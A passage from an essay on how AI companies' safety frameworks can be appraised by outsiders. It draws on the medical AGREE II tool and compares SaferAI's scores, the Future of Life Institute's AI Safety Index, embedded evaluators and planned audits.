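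However, the objection is weak for most of the sample panel's seats, because virologists, public health officials, lay members and specialists in medical evidence seldom depend on AI companies. The shortage mainly affects the seats for two AI safeguards researchers and a methodologist from AI evaluation. Suppose only 200 people in the world could fill these three seats and nine in ten had disqualifying ties. The remaining 20 would be enough for one panel that advises several developers, but not for a separate panel at each company.

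NICE also kept conflicted experts involved. When a leading specialist could not be chair, the organisers sometimes offered ordinary membership instead, and some chairs gave up consulting work to qualify. The interviews cannot show whether the guidelines were better or worse as a result, but they suggest that strict rules for the chair need not drive experts away, especially if the panel publishes the rules early enough for people to turn down disqualifying grants or fees.

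A greater worry is that a panel could be free of financial conflicts and still lean one way. Some researchers who have never taken money from an AI company may have refused it because they distrust the industry, and the exclusions could leave a panel made up entirely of such people. The body that appoints the panel should therefore consider candidates' published views as well as their income, and look for people without financial conflicts who disagree with one another.

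If the panel still cannot fill a seat, it could use the Institute of Medicine's exception and appoint someone with a conflict. It would publish the reason, keep such members in the minority, and record whether each recommendation would have passed without their votes. Readers could then look more closely at any recommendation that passed only because of those votes.

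## Does outside appraisal make safety frameworks better?

A panel free of conflicts can still do careless work, so in medicine, people who took no part in writing a guideline also score the process its developers followed. Several groups now do something similar for AI companies' safety frameworks. Their scores help readers compare documents, but they reduce risk only if companies change what they do in response.

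### How AGREE II works

AGREE II is the best-known tool for appraising clinical guidelines. An international group of guideline developers and researchers published the original AGREE in 2003, and the AGREE Next Steps Consortium's *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (2009) replaced it. It has 23 items in six domains:

| Domain | Items | What appraisers look for |
|---|---|---|
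| Scope and purpose | 3 | Clear aims, questions and population |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | The right professions on the panel, the views of patients or the public, and clearly defined users |
| Rigour of development | 8 | A systematic search, a clear route from evidence to advice, outside review and a plan for updates |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Specific recommendations that readers can find easily, and the alternatives to them |
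| Applicability | 4 | Barriers to using the advice, practical tools, costs and ways to monitor use |
| Editorial independence | 2 | No influence from the funder, and a record of how the panel dealt with competing interests |

Appraisers read the guideline and any separate account of its methods, then rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A 1 means that the guideline has no relevant information or reports it very poorly. To get a 7, it must meet all the criteria in the manual. The criteria for the item on health questions include the four parts of a clinical question and the setting. The manual recommends at least two appraisers per guideline and preferably four. Each appraiser also rates the guideline overall and decides whether to recommend it.

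The appraisers' ratings for a domain are added up and put on a scale from 0 to 100 percent:

scaled score = (obtained − minimum possible) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) × 100

Four appraisers who rate the eight items on rigour from 1 to 7 produce 32 ratings, so their total can range from 32 to 224. A total of 128 gives a score of (128 − 32) / (224 − 32) = 96 / 192, or 50 percent, which matches the average rating of 4, the middle of the scale. Dividing 128 by 224 would give 57 percent, which is too high because even a guideline with the lowest rating on every item gets 32 points.

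An average can hide a lot of disagreement. In the manual's example, four appraisers rate the three items on scope and purpose, and their totals are 17, 19, 9 and 8 out of 21. The domain score is 57 percent, which suggests a middling guideline, but the appraisers' separate scores would have been 78, 89, 33 and 28 percent.

The consortium sets no pass mark and advises against combining the six domain scores into one. A clearly written guideline may not be based on a systematic search, and a single score would hide that.

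### Do appraisers agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement between appraisers with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when appraisers give identical scores and near 0 when their scores for the same guideline are no closer than their scores for different ones. *Reliability and validity of the AGREE instrument used by physical therapists* tested the original tool and found that a single appraiser's scores seldom reached 0.75, the study's benchmark for excellent reliability. Averaging the scores of several appraisers improved reliability, most clearly when a third was added. Rigour was the most reliable domain, probably because many of its items are factual, such as whether the developers describe a search. Clinicians agreed less on whether a guideline was good overall.

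AGREE II has a somewhat better record. *An Evaluation of Web-Based Clinical Practice Guidelines* cites reliability of 0.63 to 0.84 across the domains with four reviewers. But results vary between reviews. In *A Systematic Review of Recent Clinical Practice Guidelines*, which covered 11 guidelines on high blood pressure, reviewers agreed on 88 percent of their rigour ratings for some guidelines and only 46 percent for another.

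The largest recent test suggests that training alone is not enough to make appraisers agree. In *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) appraised 227 rehabilitation guidelines. Their four appraisers studied the manual, took a tutorial and practised on a pilot sample, yet agreement ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 depending on the domain. The team then wrote a workbook with examples of high, low and very low performance on each item, and the appraisers scored the guidelines again. Agreement rose to between 0.84 and 0.92. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the same people were scoring the same guidelines for the third time.

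The workbook also helped two AI agents, though less. Agreement with the human experts rose from 0.61 to 0.71 for an agent based on DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.63 to 0.69 for one based on OpenAI's o1-mini. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better.

### High scores and sound advice

AGREE II measures how guideline developers worked and how well they reported their methods. According to its manual, it does not assess whether the recommendations are clinically valid. A panel could search the literature thoroughly, declare every interest and still misjudge the evidence, while a good specialist working alone might write correct advice that scored close to zero for rigour. *Tools for assessing the content of guidelines are needed* argues that appraisers should examine the recommendations as well as the methods.

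There is little evidence on how often good methods and good advice go together. In *Can you trust clinical practice guidelines for laparoscopic surgery?*, independent raters judged how strong each recommendation on keyhole surgery should be. In the median guideline, the raters disagreed with the stated strength of a third of the recommendations. The same guidelines had a median score of 72 percent for clarity but only 43 percent for rigour, so they would have been easy to follow whether or not their advice was well supported.

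*Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compared 44 recommendations on chest scans for COVID-19 with reference recommendations on the same questions. Eight matched in both direction and strength, 28 matched only in direction, and eight differed in direction. Only one of the 44 stated its strength explicitly, so much of the mismatch in strength may reflect how the reviewers read the wording. Nearly all the guidelines had low AGREE II scores, so the study could not show whether a higher score went with sounder advice.

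A low score for rigour is still a useful warning that readers cannot trace the advice back to evidence, but a high score is less reassuring because the panel may still have misinterpreted that evidence.

Lima and colleagues report that AGREE II scores have risen over the years. The quality of reporting has also improved. Mao and colleagues compared rehabilitation guidelines from before and after 2017, when an international group released RIGHT, a checklist of what a guideline should report. Reporting rates were 19 percentage points higher afterwards (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 26). The prediction interval, which allows for variation between comparisons, ran from 17 points lower to 56 points higher. Other standards were spreading in the same years, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase. Despite these gains, the 227 guidelines averaged only 36 percent for applicability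 and 52 percent for stakeholder involvement.

In the same study, guidelines that had gone through outside review had about 20 times the odds of being high quality (95 percent confidence interval 4.7 to 89). The true effect of review could be much smaller. The researchers defined quality by AGREE II scores, and one AGREE II item gives credit for outside review. Careful developers are also more likely to seek a review.

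### Appraising guidelines for AI in medicine

Nobody appears to have published an AGREE II appraisal of a company's safety framework. In the closest work, *Guidelines and Standard Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Shiferaw, Roloff and colleagues (2024) applied the tool to nine guidelines for reporting medical AI studies. Two of the tool's items, on health benefits and treatment options, did not fit such guidelines, so the team assigned both the median value.

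All nine did well on scope and purpose (68 to 93 percent) and editorial independence (75 to 98 percent). Rigour varied more, and only four scored above 70 percent. DECIDE-AI, which covers early clinical tests of AI systems, scored highest at 79 percent. Applicability was the weakest domain, with scores as low as 26 percent. Agreement among the four appraisers ranged from 0.62 to 0.92.

Broader collections score lower. *Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered 36 articles published between 2019 and 2022, including three on standards. The articles had an average overall rating of 4.0 out of 7 and reported about half of the items on the RIGHT checklist.

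These reviews show that appraisers can use AGREE II on documents other than patient care advice if they adapt it carefully. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* is a good example. It kept all 23 items, wrote instructions on how each applied to AI documents, and tested those instructions on three documents before the main appraisal. But reporting guidelines only tell researchers what to put in a paper, and AGREE II has no item on whether a safety framework would keep a dangerous model under control, as it has to.

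### Three tools for safety frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* dates from 2024, when only four companies had published frameworks. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators, and graders mark each criterion from A to F. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check both. To judge whether a framework is credible, graders look for a clear causal path from its rules to lower risk, then for empirical evidence and expert agreement, giving less weight to the experts.

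This goes further than AGREE II, but it makes the grader's job harder. Two appraisers can easily agree that a company describes no literature search, but they may disagree completely about whether its safeguards would stop a catastrophe. The rubric paper acknowledges that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. It suggests surveys, Delphi studies or audits as ways to apply the rubric, but does not grade any frameworks.

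In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all of whom worked at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks. They took their 65 criteria from Campos and colleagues' engineering scheme. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the industry's best provision on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

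The team scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a company could earn credit for a clearly defined threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model. One researcher first scored how frameworks identify, analyse and treat risks, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team resolved most of their differences. It published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them. But it reported no measure of agreement between independent scorers, and a reviewer who has already seen a colleague's score may be drawn towards it. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the third-placed framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

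The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI, publishes a broader appraisal, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, only one of which is safety frameworks. Staff gathered the evidence, and seven outside experts gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they liked. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

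The institute publishes only the experts' average grades, so a C could mean that everyone gave a C or that the experts were split between A and F. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own goals. For example, companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

| | AGREE II | *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
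|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How developers made and reported a guideline | Whether a framework would work, and whether outsiders can check it | What a framework commits the company to | Safety practices in general, including frameworks |
| Who scores | Two to four appraisers, working separately | Outside experts or auditors | Four SaferAI researchers | Seven outside experts |
| Single overall score? | No: the manual advises against it | No: a grade for each criterion | Yes | Yes |
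| Agreement reported? | Yes, in many studies | Not applicable: no grades given | No | No |

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the Index, so their results offer a rough check on each other:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Future of Life Institute: grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 percent | B- |
| OpenAI | 33 percent | C+ |
| Meta | 21 percent | C- |
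| Google DeepMind | 20 percent | C |
| xAI | 16 percent | D |

The Index and SaferAI rank the companies in the same order except for Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI scored only one point apart. This agreement is less reassuring because the Index took its indicators for this domain, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI. The two also assessed different documents. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause.

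Some of the Index's grades are hard to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for their safety frameworks, although neither has published one. According to the Future of Life Institute, their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than anything the companies did. DeepSeek, also a Chinese company without a published framework, got an F.

The AGREE II manual's warning about single scores also applies to ratings of safety frameworks. In SaferAI's study, xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16 percent overall. But xAI scored 22 percent for identifying risks and 5 percent for treating them, while NVIDIA scored 14 percent for each. A reader would learn much more about whether xAI had safeguards from its score for treating risks than from its overall score.

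### An illustration with Anthropic's policy

The scores below are illustrative and unpublished. They cover two AGREE II domains, applied to version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with "health benefits" read as the benefits of AI. They reflect one appraiser's reading, whereas the AGREE II manual asks for at least two appraisers.

| Item | Reason for the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
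| Systematic search for evidence | Anthropic describes none | 1 |
| Criteria for selecting evidence | None described | 1 |
| Strengths and limits of the evidence | Anthropic admits it cannot yet specify which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, but does not rate the evidence | 3 |
| Method for reaching recommendations | It is clear who approves changes, but not how they get from evidence to a rule | 3 |
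| Benefits and harms | Anthropic must weigh these for its models in separate Risk Reports | 4 |
| Link between rules and evidence | Thresholds follow from threat models, with few references to studies | 2 |
| Outside review before publication | Required for some Risk Reports, not for the policy | 2 |
| Procedure for updating | Numbered versions, board approval and a public change log | 6 |
| **Rigour of development** | (22 − 8) / (56 − 8) | **29 percent** |
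| Funder did not influence the content | The company pays for the policy and writes it | 1 |
| Competing interests recorded and addressed | Rules for outside reviewers, but not for the executives who approve the policy | 2 |
| **Editorial independence** | (3 − 2) / (14 − 2) | **8 percent** |

An appraiser who scored every item on rigour one point higher would have reached 46 percent. Appraisers often differ by that much, which is why the manual recommends using several.

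Many medical guidelines score no better than Anthropic's policy. The 11 guidelines on high blood pressure averaged 27 percent for rigour, ranging from 8 to 86 percent, and the guidelines on chest scans for COVID-19 had a median of 0 percent for editorial independence. Anthropic's policy would be typical of this group, though poor compared with the best guidelines. Its score for independence can hardly improve while the company writes the policy itself.

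Anthropic could quickly raise the score for rigour from 29 to 46 percent if it described a systematic search and its criteria for choosing studies well enough to earn a 5 on each of the first two items, which would take the total from 22 to 30. That would be a real improvement if staff did the search first and based the rules on what they found. But the document might read the same if they wrote the rules first and looked for studies afterwards.

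### Checking what companies do

Appraisers who have only a company's framework cannot tell whether the company keeps its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish such results. Stelling and colleagues noted this but scored the framework as written. Appraisal can also underrate a company, since one with careful staff but a short policy would score badly.

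Checking a company's conduct requires access to the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six people from METR now had access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

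OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The four organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements go further than the companies' earlier written commitments. In SaferAI's study, all twelve frameworks scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. But AI evaluators have access because the company agreed to it, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank. Narrow redactions can matter a great deal, as when Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment. With delays, a finding about one model may reach the public after its successor is in use. And an evaluator with an agreed scope may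 be unable to follow a problem that leads outside it.

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called the matter a "breach of trust", said its investigation had found that the three broke rules on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to the way Korbak had communicated with METR, which Korbak considered part of the job. All three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing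 to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what information the researchers passed on and what the rules said. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may have good reasons to keep some information confidential, and enforcing its rules may still frighten other staff into silence. Such disputes would be easier to judge if the company and the evaluator agreed in advance on written rules about what employees may tell the evaluator. SaferAI had already given OpenAI's framework only 25 percent for its provisions on speaking up, because the framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to refrain from retaliation. Anthropic scored 90 percent. One case does not show that such scores predict how a company will behave.

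Illinois law will require companies to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. How useful these are will depend largely on what the auditors examine. Anthropic's existing yearly check covers only whether it followed its procedures, and a company with a weak framework could pass that kind of audit every year. Appraisers could score the framework itself, while auditors check whether the company followed it.

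Auditors could check a random sample of a company's promises instead of all of them. If they looked at the records for 20 promises and found that the company had kept every one, they could be 95 percent confident that it had broken fewer than about 14 percent of its promises. That would be enough assurance for routine duties such as publishing summaries on time, but far too little for promises whose breach could cause a disaster, such as keeping safeguards on a model that might help with biological weapons. Auditors would have to check those promises every time.

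### Do companies change more than their wording?

Public grades under the 2024 rubric were meant to start a "race to the top". The Index shows little sign of one. Of the eight companies graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, only Meta improved, from D to D+. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three did not change. Part of the decline may reflect a harder test, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one expert was new to the panel. But the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

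Some frameworks became more complete over the same period, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The laws are at least as likely as the grades to have caused this, since companies aren't fined for ignoring a bad grade.

xAI's framework became vaguer while outsiders were scoring it. The version of February 2025 committed the company to having outside teams test its safeguards. In August the company replaced this with a statement that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications, and it used "may" in many other places where it had written "would". Stelling and colleagues lowered several of its scores. The earlier draft had also set specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

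Companies can also improve their scores without changing much. A framework at the industry median could raise its score from 18 to 51 percent by adopting the best provisions other companies had already written. Some of those provisions may have been easy to write. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading in capabilities. One explanation from Stelling and colleagues is that these companies face less pressure to keep their promises.

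Scoring and the law also create conflicting incentives. SaferAI gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may", while California's fines give lawyers a reason to prefer "may". Auditors could correct this by listing the promises that were too vague to check.

METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and was more positive about the August one, which is the best sign that appraisal can change more than a score. The first review identified a particular argument that needed better support, which a letter grade does not do, and Anthropic could expect METR to look again. The improvement may still have had other causes. A better argument for a model's safety also does not make the model safer unless the company finds and fixes problems while writing it.

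A fair test would compare promises that outsiders scored publicly with similar promises that they didn't, but nobody appears to have run one. For example, SaferAI could randomly split 60 criteria in half, publish the scores for one half and withhold the rest for a year. Auditors would then check how well companies had kept their promises on all 60 criteria. If companies had improved their wording on the published half but kept those promises no more often than the others, publishing the scores would have changed only the documents. With about a dozen companies, the test could detect only a large effect, and readers would wait a year for half the scores.
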